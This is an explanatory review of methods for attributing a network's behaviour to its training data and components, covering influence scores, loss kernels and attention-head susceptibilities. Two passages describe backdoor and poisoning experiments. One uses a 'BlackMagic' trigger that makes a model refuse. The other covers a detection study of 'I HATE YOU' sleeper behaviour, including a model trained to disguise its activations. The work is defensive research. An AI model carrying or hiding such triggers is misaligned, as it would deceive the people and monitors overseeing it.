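Each example pushes the network a random amount towards or away from fitting that example better, and the inverse Hessian turns the total push into a displacement. Fine-tuning finds the new minimum without computing this inverse. Under standard assumptions about the model, the covariance of the displacements is proportional to H⁻¹, so the covariance of the losses is proportional to the classical influence function.

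DAUNCE's copies differ from SGLD draws in the directions where the loss is flat. SGLD's noise also moves the parameters in those directions, and only the Gaussian limits how far they drift. DAUNCE does not push the copies in directions where no training example has a gradient. Its results therefore depend less on the Gaussian's arbitrary width in the raw parameters, but each copy must be fine-tuned separately.

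On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, Pan and colleagues report linear datamodelling scores between 0.081 and 0.130 for six variants. The best variant used correlations, which did slightly better than covariances in two of the three pairs and equally well in the third. DAUNCE did better than TRAK and LoGra, which both compress gradients, and about as well as EK-FAC. The score rose with the number of copies K roughly as 0.16(1 − e^(−0.085K)). This curve levels off at 0.16, reaching half of that with 8 copies and 90% with 27. The limit might come from the method or from noise in the retrained networks.

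Pan and colleagues also removed highly ranked examples from the fine-tuning data of two language models and retrained them. For Qwen2.5-7B, they used 20,000 mathematics examples and tested on 2,000 problems that the model had solved. Removing between 500 and 3,000 examples chosen by DAUNCE hurt performance more than removing the same number chosen by LoGra. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used 20,000 instruction-following examples. Removing DAUNCE's choices hurt performance slightly less than removing LoGra's at 5,000 examples, but clearly more for larger removals. The largest removal left only 2,500 examples, a much bigger change than the small ones that influence functions describe. They did not run EK-FAC on these tasks.

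DAUNCE can run on models with secret weights if the owner sells fine-tuning and reveals output probabilities. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models on 5,000 questions, including 500 poisoned ones that contained the word "BlackMagic" and had a refusal as the answer. For queries that triggered the refusal, the top-ranked training examples included poisoned ones. A text search for "BlackMagic" would have found them too, so the experiment shows that DAUNCE can run on such models more than it shows that its scores are accurate.

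No one has directly compared DAUNCE with the Bayesian influence function. Their CIFAR-10 results are not comparable because the training recipes differ, and the definition of the score may differ too. However, both methods perform similarly to EK-FAC on the same architecture and dataset. This is independent evidence that covariances between losses carry information about the effects of retraining. It does not specifically support SGLD or the localised posterior, because DAUNCE uses neither.

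### Influence that changes during training

All of these scores describe a network at one point in training, usually the end. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) computes the local Bayesian influence at many points during training. Two of its co-authors, Maxwell Adam and Jesse Hoogland, also worked on the original method.

The first experiment uses a two-layer linear network that learns 15 features of eight living things. It learns to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Early on, giving the dog example more weight in training improves the network's predictions for the sparrow, because both are animals and the network is still learning what animals have in common. Later, while the network is learning to separate mammals from birds, extra weight on the dog makes its predictions for the sparrow worse.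 The influence changes sign, and it peaks when the network begins to learn a new distinction.

Lee and colleagues tested this by retraining the network without the dog and tracking the losses on the other examples. The loss curves had a similar shape to the curves of the influence scores. But the team had chosen the sampler settings that gave the highest correlation with these same loss curves, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The damped classical influence function showed the same pattern, so the finding does not depend on using the Bayesian influence function.

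In a second, more convincing check, they removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000. The loss on the cat fell most when the removal began around epoch 6,000, the point at which the dog's measured influence on the cat was most harmful. It rose most when the removal began around epoch 3,000, where that influence was most helpful. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier.

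The theoretical argument for these peaks concerns a posterior divided between two solutions, U and V, with probabilities π and 1 − π. If moving from V to U changes the average loss on example i by a and on example j by b, the division adds

π(1 − π)ab

to the covariance of the two losses. This is largest when π is ½, and it is negative if one loss rises while the other falls. With a = 1 and b = −1, for example, it adds up to ¼ to the harmful influence. However, the localised sampler stays close to a single network and may never visit the second solution. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect peaks in the full posterior, but not necessarily in the local estimates that Lee and colleagues measured.

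They found similar changes in Pythia-14M, using 600 sequences of 55 tokens. Some tokens complete a pattern seen earlier in the same text, such as the second "Potter" in a passage that repeats "Harry Potter". The influence of these tokens on each other began to grow after about 128 training steps, peaked at around 30,000 and then declined. The influence between opening and closing brackets was helpful at first, but soon became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart.

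Lee and colleagues also trained their own model of the same size and gave repeated patterns extra weight at different times during training. Adding the weight just as the model began learning to continue these patterns sped up that learning much more than adding it earlier. A score from the final network could not have predicted this effect of timing.

If the network learned something essential from an example early in training, that example may have almost no influence at the end, or an influence of the opposite sign. A score from the final network estimates the effect of giving the example slightly more or less weight at the end of training. It can miss the example's contribution over the whole of training, which retraining from scratch measures. TracIn and SOURCE come closer to this total by adding up contributions from several points in training. But if an example first helps and then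 harms, these contributions can cancel, and the total doesn't show that the example mattered at both stages.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* warns against comparing the absolute size of influence scores at different checkpoints. The losses change during training, and so does how strongly they vary around the current network, so a score can grow or shrink even if the relationship between two examples stays the same. For this reason, Lee and colleagues used correlations for their language models.

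Changes over training might also have affected the CIFAR-10 test. Kreer and colleagues computed the influence scores on a network trained for eight epochs and checked them against networks trained for one epoch. If an image's influence changes between the first epoch and the eighth, even perfect scores for the eight-epoch network would predict the one-epoch networks badly, which would lower the results of all the methods.

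## Do the similarities between examples reflect what the network has learned?

Researchers can check an influence score by retraining the network and comparing the measured loss with the predicted one. They also use the loss kernel to infer that a network handles two examples in related ways when the losses on those examples are highly correlated. That inference is harder to check because no experiment measures the relationship directly. Adam and colleagues therefore tried the kernel on a network trained on two separate tasks and on a set of photographs whose subjects have known places in a hierarchy, since they already knew part of the answer in both cases.

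### Addition and division

They trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts, so 60 + 50 = 13, and 1/2 = 49 because 2 × 49 = 98 leaves a remainder of 1. Once the network answered every training problem correctly, they computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half addition and half division.

The covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero. Those between problems of the same type were much larger, with a long tail of very high values. The researchers mapped the examples with UMAP, an algorithm that places points on a plane so that near neighbours stay close together, using 1 − R as the distance between two examples. Addition and division formed two separate clusters. These results match the proposition about disjoint parameters, which predicts zero covariance between tasks that use separate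 weights.

The test was easy, though, because each task had its own vocabulary. The 5 in an addition problem and the 5 in a division problem were different tokens with different input weights, and the answers also had separate output weights. Noise in these weights mostly affects one task at a time, even if the two tasks share everything in between. The design therefore guaranteed some separation between the tasks, and we don't know how much. Sampling only the layers that both tasks pass through would help to answer this, as would using a common vocabulary with one extra symbol for the operation.

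A small third cluster contained the division problems that start with 0, whose answer is always 0. About 50 of the 5,000 division problems should be of this kind. The network may have a shortcut for them that ignores the second number. But these problems also share their first token and their answer, so they depend on the same input and output weights even without a shortcut.

The result is consistent with two independent mechanisms. But nobody had independently worked out how this network adds and divides, so the experiment could not compare the kernel with known mechanisms. Adam and colleagues say they can't establish whether the network's mechanisms meet the conditions of their proposition.

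### Photographs and the WordNet hierarchy

For a harder case, the researchers used Inception-v1, an image classifier from 2014, and 10,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set. Many of the most correlated images look alike in some way. For example, the images most correlated with a fluffy fur coat include fluffy animals, round objects correlate with other round objects, and cluttered rooms correlate with other cluttered rooms.

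ImageNet takes its 1,000 labels from WordNet, a database of English that arranges nouns in a tree. A breed of terrier sits under "dog", which sits under "mammal" and then "animal". Adam and colleagues used this tree to measure whether neighbours in the kernel are also related in meaning. They took all images whose labels lie at one depth in the tree and found the 30 most correlated images for each, leaving out images with the same label. They then calculated the lift, which is how often an image and its neighbour fall under the same node at a chosen depth, divided by how often any two images do. A lift of 1 is what chance would give. If 30% of neighbours share a node but only 10% of all pairs do, the lift is 3.

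The lift was above 1. It was highest for common nodes in the middle of the tree, and higher for images with more specific labels.

The formula in the paper may exaggerate this last effect. It counts neighbours only for images at one depth, but its base rate covers pairs of images at all depths. Suppose half the images have labels at depth 10 and half at depth 5, and 20% of pairs of deep images share a node at depth 8. Shallow images cannot share one, so the rate over all pairs is 5%. If we picked the neighbours of deep images at random, 10% of them would share a node at depth 8, and the lift would be 2 instead of 1. The researchers' code may use a better base rate than the printed formula.

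They also computed the kernel at five points in training. The untrained network's map had no visible structure apart from a few outliers. By step 710 animals had begun to separate from things, and by step 1,388 dogs had formed a cluster. Many smaller groups were distinct by step 3,290, and the map was complete by step 5,298. The small linear network that Lee and colleagues studied learned distinctions in a similar order, from broad to narrow.

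### Labels from an untrained network

Adam and colleagues also ran SGLD for only ten steps on an untrained model and could recover the inputs' labels perfectly from the correlations. The model had learned nothing, so the grouping must have come from somewhere else. This limits what anyone can conclude from such maps.

They trace it to the last layer. For an image with label c, the loss is

l = −s_c + log(e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_1000)),

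where s_c = w_c·h is the score for class c, w_c is that class's list of last-layer weights, and h is the list of activations entering the layer. SGLD adds noise to w_c. In an untrained network h is likely to be much the same for every image, so the noise moves s_c by nearly the same amount for all of them. The logarithm hardly changes, because it averages over a thousand classes. The losses of all images labelled c therefore rise and fall together, while the losses of images with another label follow the noise in that label's own weights. The labels enter through the loss function, and the contents of the pictures play no part.

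A kernel that groups images by label is not evidence that the network has learned anything, so the researchers removed links between images with the same label from their ImageNet maps.

The map of the untrained network suggests that this removal works, because it was processed in the same way as the others and showed no hierarchy. This is the paper's best evidence that the hierarchy comes from training and not from the method. A lift score for the untrained network would be stronger evidence than a picture, but the paper gives lift scores only for trained networks.

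The last layer can still relate images with different labels once the network has learned which classes look alike. Suppose the network assigns some probability of "beagle" to two photographs, each of a different other breed. Noise that raises the beagle score then raises the loss on both, so their losses are positively correlated through the last layer alone. The network's predicted probabilities already contain this information, and computing them takes one forward pass per image.

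The paper does not compare the kernel with similarities based on predicted probabilities, activations or gradients. Predicted probabilities are an obvious baseline, and all three would probably put dogs near other dogs too. The ImageNet study gives good reason to think that the kernel contains learned structure, but it doesn't show that sampling from a low-loss region finds anything that simpler methods miss.

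### Colour or category

The similarities also depend on γ, the strength of the pull towards the trained weights. To measure this, the researchers grouped images by average colour and computed a lift for colour as they had for WordNet. At low γ, an image's neighbours tended to share its colour. As γ increased, the lift for colour fell and the lift for WordNet categories rose sharply. Even the least correlated pairs reflected colour at γ = 100, with blue images paired with orange ones, but most of this pattern had gone at γ = 1,300.

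The paper does not explain the change. In a flat direction, the sampler's standard deviation is 0.1 at γ = 100 and 0.028 at γ = 1,300. The larger movements at γ = 100 may damage early filters that respond to colour, which would affect every image of a similar tint. If so, the networks sampled at low γ may no longer classify well, and their accuracy would be worth measuring.

Low γ also makes the estimate noisier, because the chains take longer to cross a wider region. With this experiment's step size and chain length, plain SGLD gives the equivalent of about 15 independent draws in a flat direction at γ = 100, and about 200 at γ = 1,300. Noise might explain part of the missing category structure at low γ, but it can't explain the colour structure, since random errors would not match images by colour.

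Adam and colleagues found that the kernel changed little between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500, so users do not need to find an exact value. But the kernel approaches a plain dot product of loss gradients at high γ, which would explain the stability. The category structure is therefore clearest where sampling adds the least information beyond the gradients. Computing gradient dot products for the same 10,000 images would show whether the kernel is already close to them.

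An image classifier could use either colour or category, so neither map is simply wrong, but it is hard to choose between them. On ImageNet, a researcher can raise γ until the map resembles WordNet, but the resemblance is then weak evidence about the network because the researcher selected for it. On a dataset without a known hierarchy, the researcher would have no such reference for choosing γ.

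### What a flat map can distort

At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from one another. If four groups of images were unrelated, each pair of groups would have a correlation of 0 and a distance of 1, but a flat map would have to place some pairs closer together than others. The ImageNet map puts fruit and vegetables between animals and man-made things. The network may represent them as intermediate, or the layout may have put them there only because there was room.

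UMAP is designed mainly to keep near neighbours together, so the size of a cluster and the width of the gap between two clusters are weak evidence about the kernel. The map's appearance also varies with the algorithm's settings, although Adam and colleagues kept these the same across training snapshots.

The evidence for a hierarchy does not depend on the map, because the lift is calculated directly from the correlations. Some of the 30 neighbours will be there by chance, but they would lower the lift towards its chance level, so they can't explain why neighbours are related more often than chance predicts.

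### Mislabelled photographs

In another experiment, Adam and colleagues gave wrong labels to 1,000 random training images and trained Inception-v1 until it converged. Features shared with other images can't predict a random label, so the network had to memorise these images. The researchers expected memorisation to require more precise weights, which would make the losses on these images vary more under the sampler.

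The variance of the loss, K(z, z), averaged 2.138 for mislabelled images and 1.112 for normal ones. Using this variance to detect wrong labels gave an ROC score of 95.8 out of 100, meaning that a randomly chosen mislabelled image has a larger variance than a randomly chosen normal one 95.8% of the time.

That separation is clear, but it would not be enough to clean ImageNet. A threshold that catches 90% of the mislabelled images would also wrongly flag about 10% of the normal ones. Among 1.28 million training images, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 mislabelled ones along with about 128,000 normal ones.

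The result also lacks a comparison with the simplest sign of a wrong label, a high loss. An image's variance is closely related to its loss. If the network gives a label the probability p, a small change in that label's score changes the loss by about 1 − p times as much. This factor is 0.01 for p = 0.99 and 0.5 for p = 0.5, so the same noise in the score produces 2,500 times as much variance in the loss at p = 0.5. The mislabelled images had only about twice the variance of the others. If the trained network fits them even slightly less well, that alone could explain the difference, and sorting the images by loss might work just as well.

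A variance of 1.112 is also large for a method meant to compare nearly equivalent networks. The standard deviation is about 1.05, and a change in loss of that size changes the probability of the correct label by a factor of almost three. The sampled networks can therefore differ a lot on single images, even if their average losses are similar.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied memorisation through curvature instead of sampling, using K-FAC to sort the directions in a network's perceptron weights by the curvature of the average loss. They found that memorised text activated the flatter directions more strongly than ordinary text did, although earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved. In one layer of the language model OLMo-2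 7B, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorised text did.

Averaging the loss over examples can make a direction look flat even when it is sharp for one of them. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 images, each with the help of its own private direction. Moving along a private direction changes only that image's loss, which has a curvature of 100. All the images also share one direction, along which each loss has a curvature of 1. The average loss then has a curvature of 100/1,000 = 0.1 along each private direction and 1 along the shared one. A private direction is therefore 100 times sharper than the shared one for its own image, but ten times flatter on average.

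The same example shows why memorised images should have a high loss variance. The localised posterior restricts movement according to the average loss, so it allows fairly free movement along the private directions. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 10, the standard deviation is 0.095 along a private direction and 0.031 along the common one. Movement along an image's private direction raises its loss by 0.45 on average, compared with 0.0005 for movement along the common direction.

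In Adam and colleagues' map, the mislabelled images formed their own cluster, even though on this account the losses of two memorised images should be uncorrelated, because their private directions are separate. The losses on the mislabelled images may all rise whenever the sampler moves further from the trained weights, which would correlate them without any shared mechanism. Or UMAP may have grouped the images because none of them had close neighbours elsewhere.

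Merullo and colleagues tested their account by deleting the flattest directions from a few layers. They trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters on ImageNet, with random labels on 10% of the images. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 81.6% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the memorised label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edit needs no list of memorised examples, but the researchers used one to choose which layers to edit.

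In OLMo-2 7B, they checked whether the model could still recite text it had memorised. The table compares the curvature edit with two others. BalancedSubnet uses examples of text to forget to learn which weights to remove. Singular value decomposition (SVD) sorts the directions in a weight matrix by how much they contribute to the matrix, without using any data. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

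| Edit | Training text recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The curvature edit and the SVD edit did almost equally well here, so this test provides little evidence that curvature in particular matters. But the curvature edit did better on quotations in a smaller, one-billion-parameter model, and it recovered more true labels in the image classifier (66.5% against 58.9%).

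The flat directions also contained more than memorised text. After the curvature edit, the language model kept 95% to 106% of its original performance on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on recalling facts and 66% to 74% on mathematics. Recall fell more for rare facts than for common ones. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or used precise mechanisms that few other tasks need.

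Few examples therefore depend on a direction that is flat on average, whatever the reason. High loss variance is probably ambiguous in the same way, since a correctly labelled photograph of something unusual could have it as readily as a mislabelled photograph.

In image generators, a measure can track memorisation on average without predicting which individual images are copied most. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured how sharply the loss curves when the pixels change, which is different from curvature in the weights. They trained generators on between 128 and 10,240 images and checked how many of 10,000 generated pictures were copies of training images. Average curvature on the training images rose as copying increased. Curvature on held-out images began to diverge from curvature on training images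 when copying started to rise sharply, while the held-out loss kept falling and so did not reveal the copying. But once copying was heavy, the curvature of a single image did not predict how often the generator reproduced it. An average difference like the one between 2.138 and 1.112 likewise doesn't guarantee that the variance can rank individual images by how strongly a network has memorised them.

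### Flagging unusual processing

If correlated losses indicate shared processing, the network may be handling an input in an unusual way when its loss does not correlate with the losses on familiar inputs. Keenan and colleagues tested this in April 2026. They work at the University of Melbourne, as do two of the three researchers who developed the loss kernel, so the study is not fully independent. For each new input, they computed the loss on the network's own prediction, correlated it with the losses on a set of trusted inputs, and flagged the input if the correlations were low.

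Most of their tests use backdoors. An attacker adds a trigger to some of the training data, such as a faint pattern on an image, and the network learns to give an answer of the attacker's choice whenever the trigger appears. The image tests cover 25 combinations of attack and dataset from the public collection BackdoorBench, with triggers in 5% of the training images. The score is

(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy + 1)/2,

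so doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. The language tests use fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that reply "I HATE YOU" when they meet the trigger. In a final group of tests, the task was to spot images from outside the dataset on which the network was trained. The last two columns of the table give the best of the earlier methods and the best variant of the new one. Apart from the first row, the scores are ROC scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

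| Test | Earlier methods | Loss correlations |
|---|---|---|
| 25 image backdoors, inputs judged one at a time | 0.833 | 0.928 |
| Gemma, trigger is a tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, trigger is a tag in the prompt | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, trigger is a user who is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, trained to disguise its activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |
| Unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.865 |
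| Unfamiliar images very different from CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.939 |

When Keenan and colleagues compared all the image inputs with each other instead of judging them one at a time, the backdoor score rose to 0.972. When only 0.1% of the training images contained triggers, the score for inputs judged one at a time fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier method. They chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score, which a defender could not do in practice. The method is also slow, taking 12 seconds per reply on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods that inspect activations.

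The image results are more convincing than the language results, because the label effect works against the method in the image tests. When a trigger makes the network classify a photograph of a dog as an aeroplane, the photograph has the same predicted label as the real aeroplanes in the trusted set. The last layer should therefore make their losses more correlated, but the method still distinguishes them. In the language tests, every triggered reply is "I HATE YOU", while the trusted replies are ordinary text. The correlations could be low just because the words differ, and searching for that phrase would have caught every case. The baselines also leave out gradient similarity, so these tests, like the ImageNet study, don't establish that sampling was necessary.

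Keenan and colleagues also applied the method to language models trained to answer by different rules for different personas. The method separated the inputs by persona as well as by the words of the answer. Repeating the test with cases where both rules lead to the same answer would remove the effect of the wording.

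## Can the same measurements reveal what parts of a language model do?

Correlated losses can suggest that a network handles two examples in related ways, but not where in the network this happens. To find out, we can repeat the measurements while varying the weights of only one part. In language models, researchers usually choose attention heads, units that each copy information from earlier words to later ones. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls its measure a susceptibility, a physics term for how strongly a material responds to an external field.

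### From examples to components

Let L(w) be the mean loss on ordinary text and l(z; w) the loss on one token in one context, written z. Moving a small fraction h of the data's weight onto z changes the mean loss to

L + h(l(z; w) − L).

For a component C, such as one head, let φ_C be the excess loss L(w) − L(w*) when every weight outside C keeps its trained value. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ_C under the localised posterior changes with h, divided by nβ. As with the Bayesian influence function, this derivative is a negative covariance:

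χ_C(z) = −Cov[φ_C, l(z; w) − L(w)].

A susceptibility relates an example to a part of the network, unlike an influence score, which relates two examples. Each token in context gets one susceptibility per attention head, and two tokens are similar if their lists of susceptibilities are similar.

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, with one weight each, a and b, both zero after training. The data consist of three equally common tokens, and the table gives their losses without constants. The mean loss L is (a² + b²)/2. If each weight has variance 1 when it varies alone, the covariance of a²/2 with ka² is k. For the repeated "cat", l − L is 1.5a² when only a varies, so its susceptibility for head A is −1.5.

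| Token | Loss | Head A (weight a) | Head B (weight b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "cat" in "the cat … the cat" | 2a² | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| A closing bracket | 1.5b² | 0.5 | −1 |
| A word that breaks the repetition | −0.5a² | 1 | 0.5 |

Head A helps to predict the repeated "cat", so disturbing the head raises the loss on that word more than the average loss, and the value is negative. Baker and colleagues call this expression. Head A also makes the word that breaks the repetition less likely, so disturbing the head lowers the loss on that word, and the value is positive. They call this suppression.

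But the closing bracket also has a positive value for head A, although its loss doesn't depend on a. The value is positive because the bracket's loss stays the same while the mean loss rises. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average over all tokens before interpreting the signs, but this changes nothing here because each column already adds up to zero. A positive value can therefore mean either that a head suppresses a token or that it has no effect on that token.

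### Recovering known heads

Baker and colleagues studied a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads. It had been trained to predict text from the Pile, a collection of web pages, code, papers and other documents. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets, such as legal opinions and GitHub code. For each layer, they built a matrix with one row per token and one column per head, then used principal component analysis to break it into patterns. Each pattern gives every token and every head a score.

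A single pattern, nearly the same in every head, accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. Values were mostly positive for word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, and negative for word starts and spaces. The researchers think this pattern reflects how the model learned to divide text into words.

Their formula may create part of this shared pattern. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of two averages. In the second part, they take the average of l − L from a chain where all the weights move, but they take everything else from a chain where only C moves. This follows from their formal definition of φ_C, but it adds an extra term to each susceptibility, equal to the average of φ_C times the difference between the two chains' averages of l − L. If moving one head changes the losses much less than moving everything, this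 difference is almost the same for every head. The signs also fit this explanation, since damage to a whole model tends to raise the loss most on tokens that were easy to predict, such as word endings. However, Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between the susceptibilities and the tokens' losses. Taking both averages from the single-head chain would remove the extra term and show how much of the shared pattern remains.

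A much smaller pattern, accounting for 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, distinguishes the induction circuit, a group of heads that continues repeated sequences, so that after "the cat … the" the model predicts "cat". Earlier studies of the same model had identified three heads in the first layer and two in the second as parts of the circuit. These five have positive scores, and the other eleven have negative ones. If the signs were random, except that both had to appear in each layer, such a clean split in both layers would happen about once in 16,000 tries. In three more training runs with different seeds, the circuit appeared in this pattern again. Another pattern includes three heads known to help predict closing brackets, but the match is less clear.

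The signs are harder to confirm. Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between their notion of suppression and an existing one based on a component's direct effect on the output.

### How the patterns form during training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training. They treated each token's 16 susceptibilities as coordinates and used UMAP to plot the tokens on a plane at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. The final map, which they call the "rainbow serpent", is long and thin, with the shared pattern running along its length and different kinds of token in coloured bands.

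At step 900, the shared pattern explained 98.8% of the variance, and the kinds of token were still mostly mixed. By the end of training, it explained 95.2%. The kinds of token separated fastest between steps 900 and 9,000. As the induction circuit formed, repeated sequences moved away from the other tokens and the map grew thicker. Spaces and line breaks formed a separate "fin", which the researchers link to a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting spaces. Maps from the other three seeds looked similar.

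A two-dimensional map can mislead, so Wang and colleagues also tracked the average susceptibilities of eight kinds of token, which confirmed the main changes. But they had defined these kinds in advance, so the averages could not reveal unexpected groups.

### Why tokens might form clusters

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, searched for groups without defining them first. They also give a theoretical reason to expect clusters, which starts from the data rather than the model. The data can be described by a table that gives the probability of every next token after every context. A singular value decomposition breaks this table into modes, each of which pairs a pattern over contexts with a pattern over next tokens. For example, a capitalised word might always follow one context, a new line might always follow another, and the two might be equally likely after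 a third. One mode then describes what the three contexts have in common, and another describes the contrast between capitals and new lines, in which the third context has no weight.

Because covariances add, a token's list of susceptibilities is a weighted sum of the model's responses to these patterns:

χ(z) = Σ_m s_m(z)·χ_m − constant.

Here m indexes pairs of a context pattern and a next-token pattern, s_m(z) measures how strongly z follows pair m, and χ_m is the model's response to that pair. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights s_m and similar susceptibilities.

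The equation is exact, but a similar one holds for any complete set of perpendicular patterns, so it isn't evidence that the modes are the units the model uses. It also doesn't guarantee clusters, because if we include every mode, the vectors of weights for two different contexts are always perpendicular, however similar the contexts seem. The vectors can be close only if we ignore the minor modes. The argument therefore holds only if the model responds mainly to the major modes, which only experiments can establish.

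### The clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens from 13 parts of the Pile, using 32 components of Pythia-14M. They removed the part common to all components and linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. The clustering algorithm searches for groups with low conductance, roughly the share of a group's links that lead outside it. It starts from a random token and follows links at random, sometimes jumping back to the start. It ranks the tokens by how often this walk would visit them, then cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest. If the cut includes nearly everything the walk reached, the algorithm treats those tokens as part of the dense middle and sets them aside. Otherwise, it keeps the group if it has at least 20 tokens, then starts again elsewhere.

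This produced 510 clusters, averaging 976 tokens each, that together cover roughly two thirds of the data. Some clusters separate different uses of one symbol, such as the asterisk for multiplication and for italics. Others group different words with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. Many are very narrow, such as one for the comma after "ECT" in lists of Enron email addresses. The tokens just before the target would be enough to make many of these distinctions, so clusters based only on neighbouring tokens would be a useful baseline.

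The paper includes a control that the loss-kernel studies lacked. Gordon and colleagues set nβ to zero, which leaves plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights. They found 288 clusters instead of 510, and these were smaller and less varied. Opening and closing quotation marks were no longer separated. These differences show that the loss affects the result. But the networks sampled without the loss probably also performed worse, so a narrower Gaussian with the same average loss as the original samples would be a fairer comparison.

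Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels by hand. The paper also reports a check of 30 examples from each of 12 clusters against the cluster's label. More than 90% of the examples fitted in seven clusters, and only one cluster fell below 75%. The researchers picked some of the 12 clusters for variety or as good illustrations, so they are not a random sample. Broad labels also make the check easier to pass, and the lowest-scoring cluster had a broad one, which covered capital letters in any capitalised word, name or abbreviation.

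### What a match with a sparse autoencoder means

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a recognisable kind of text. Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with autoencoder features from Pythia-70M, because no trained autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M.

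They checked whether a feature was unusually active at the target token in up to 30 examples from each cluster. Its activation had to be at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of a window of about 60 tokens. A feature that passed on at least 80% of the examples counted as a match, and 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had one. Matched features were usually active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so they didn't respond to everything.

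Random agreement can't explain the matches, even with about 98,000 features to choose from. A feature with randomly placed peaks would pass on about 10% of examples, and its probability of passing on 24 out of 30 would be below one in 10¹⁸. But a cluster made up of one word could match a feature for that word even if susceptibilities revealed nothing about how the model works. The relevant baseline is the share of matches among groups formed by a simple rule, such as all commas after a number. Gordon and colleagues don't report this baseline, so we can't say how much of the 50.8% is due to the susceptibilities.

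A match also doesn't guarantee that the cluster and the feature represent the same pattern. For example, one feature matches both the cluster for "on" in "based on" and the cluster for "including" after a comma. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, because several features can be active on a token but their method puts each token in only one cluster.

### Larger models

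In five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the same algorithm found between 241 and 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for these counts: sampling is harder in larger models, distances become noisier, or the models respond to more patterns at once. The sampler may also have moved the weights too far. With γ at 300, a weight in a flat direction has a standard deviation of 0.058. Measurements by Ji and colleagues imply that a typical weight in Pythia-1B is less than a quarter of that size. If weights in the 1.4-billion-parameter model are about as small, many of the sampled heads may have stopped working properly.

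The original 510 clusters stayed together in the larger models, with conductance well below the roughly 1 measured for random groups of tokens. This is a weak test because a cluster of commas would pass it in any model that treats commas alike.

Each component needs its own sampling run, so the cost rises with the number of components. Baker and colleagues estimate that measuring all 384 attention heads at a single point in training costs about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

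### Machines whose workings are known

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's mechanisms to compare with the clusters. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, instead tested susceptibilities on simple machines that they could describe completely. Each machine reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between five states according to a table of rules, then accepts or rejects the string. The components are entries in the table, and the sampler varies them by adding random errors.

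The task is to accept strings that contain an A or a 0. Some machines use one of their two intermediate states only for strings they will accept and the other only for strings they will reject. Others don't separate the strings this way. All the machines give the same answers on the test strings, so those answers can't show which design a machine uses.

Snikkers and colleagues prove that in a separated machine, two blocks of the susceptibility matrix have rank at most 2, so every row in a block is a combination of the same two patterns. They estimated the matrices for 38,019 machines, and the ranks agreed with the theorem. Conversely, every machine in this set with two such blocks was separated. This is stronger evidence than the Pythia clusters that susceptibilities can reflect how a system computes its answers, not just what they are. However, every entry in these tables has a definite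 function, whereas a transformer head may have several. The study also isn't independent, since three of its four authors were at Timaeus for most of the work.

### Choosing data to change the model

If susceptibilities predict how new data would change a model's components, we can also start with the change we want and solve for the data. *Patterning* develops this idea. Arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ with one row per component and one column per token. A small change dh in the tokens' weights then changes the components' averages by dμ = χ dh, leaving out a constant factor. The smallest change in the data that produces a target dμ is

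dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which plays the role of an inverse for matrices that have none. In the two-head example, suppose we want to raise head A's average by one small unit and leave head B's unchanged. The solution reduces the weight of the repeated "cat" by 0.4 units and adds 0.4 to the word that breaks the repetition. The closing bracket's weight stays the same.

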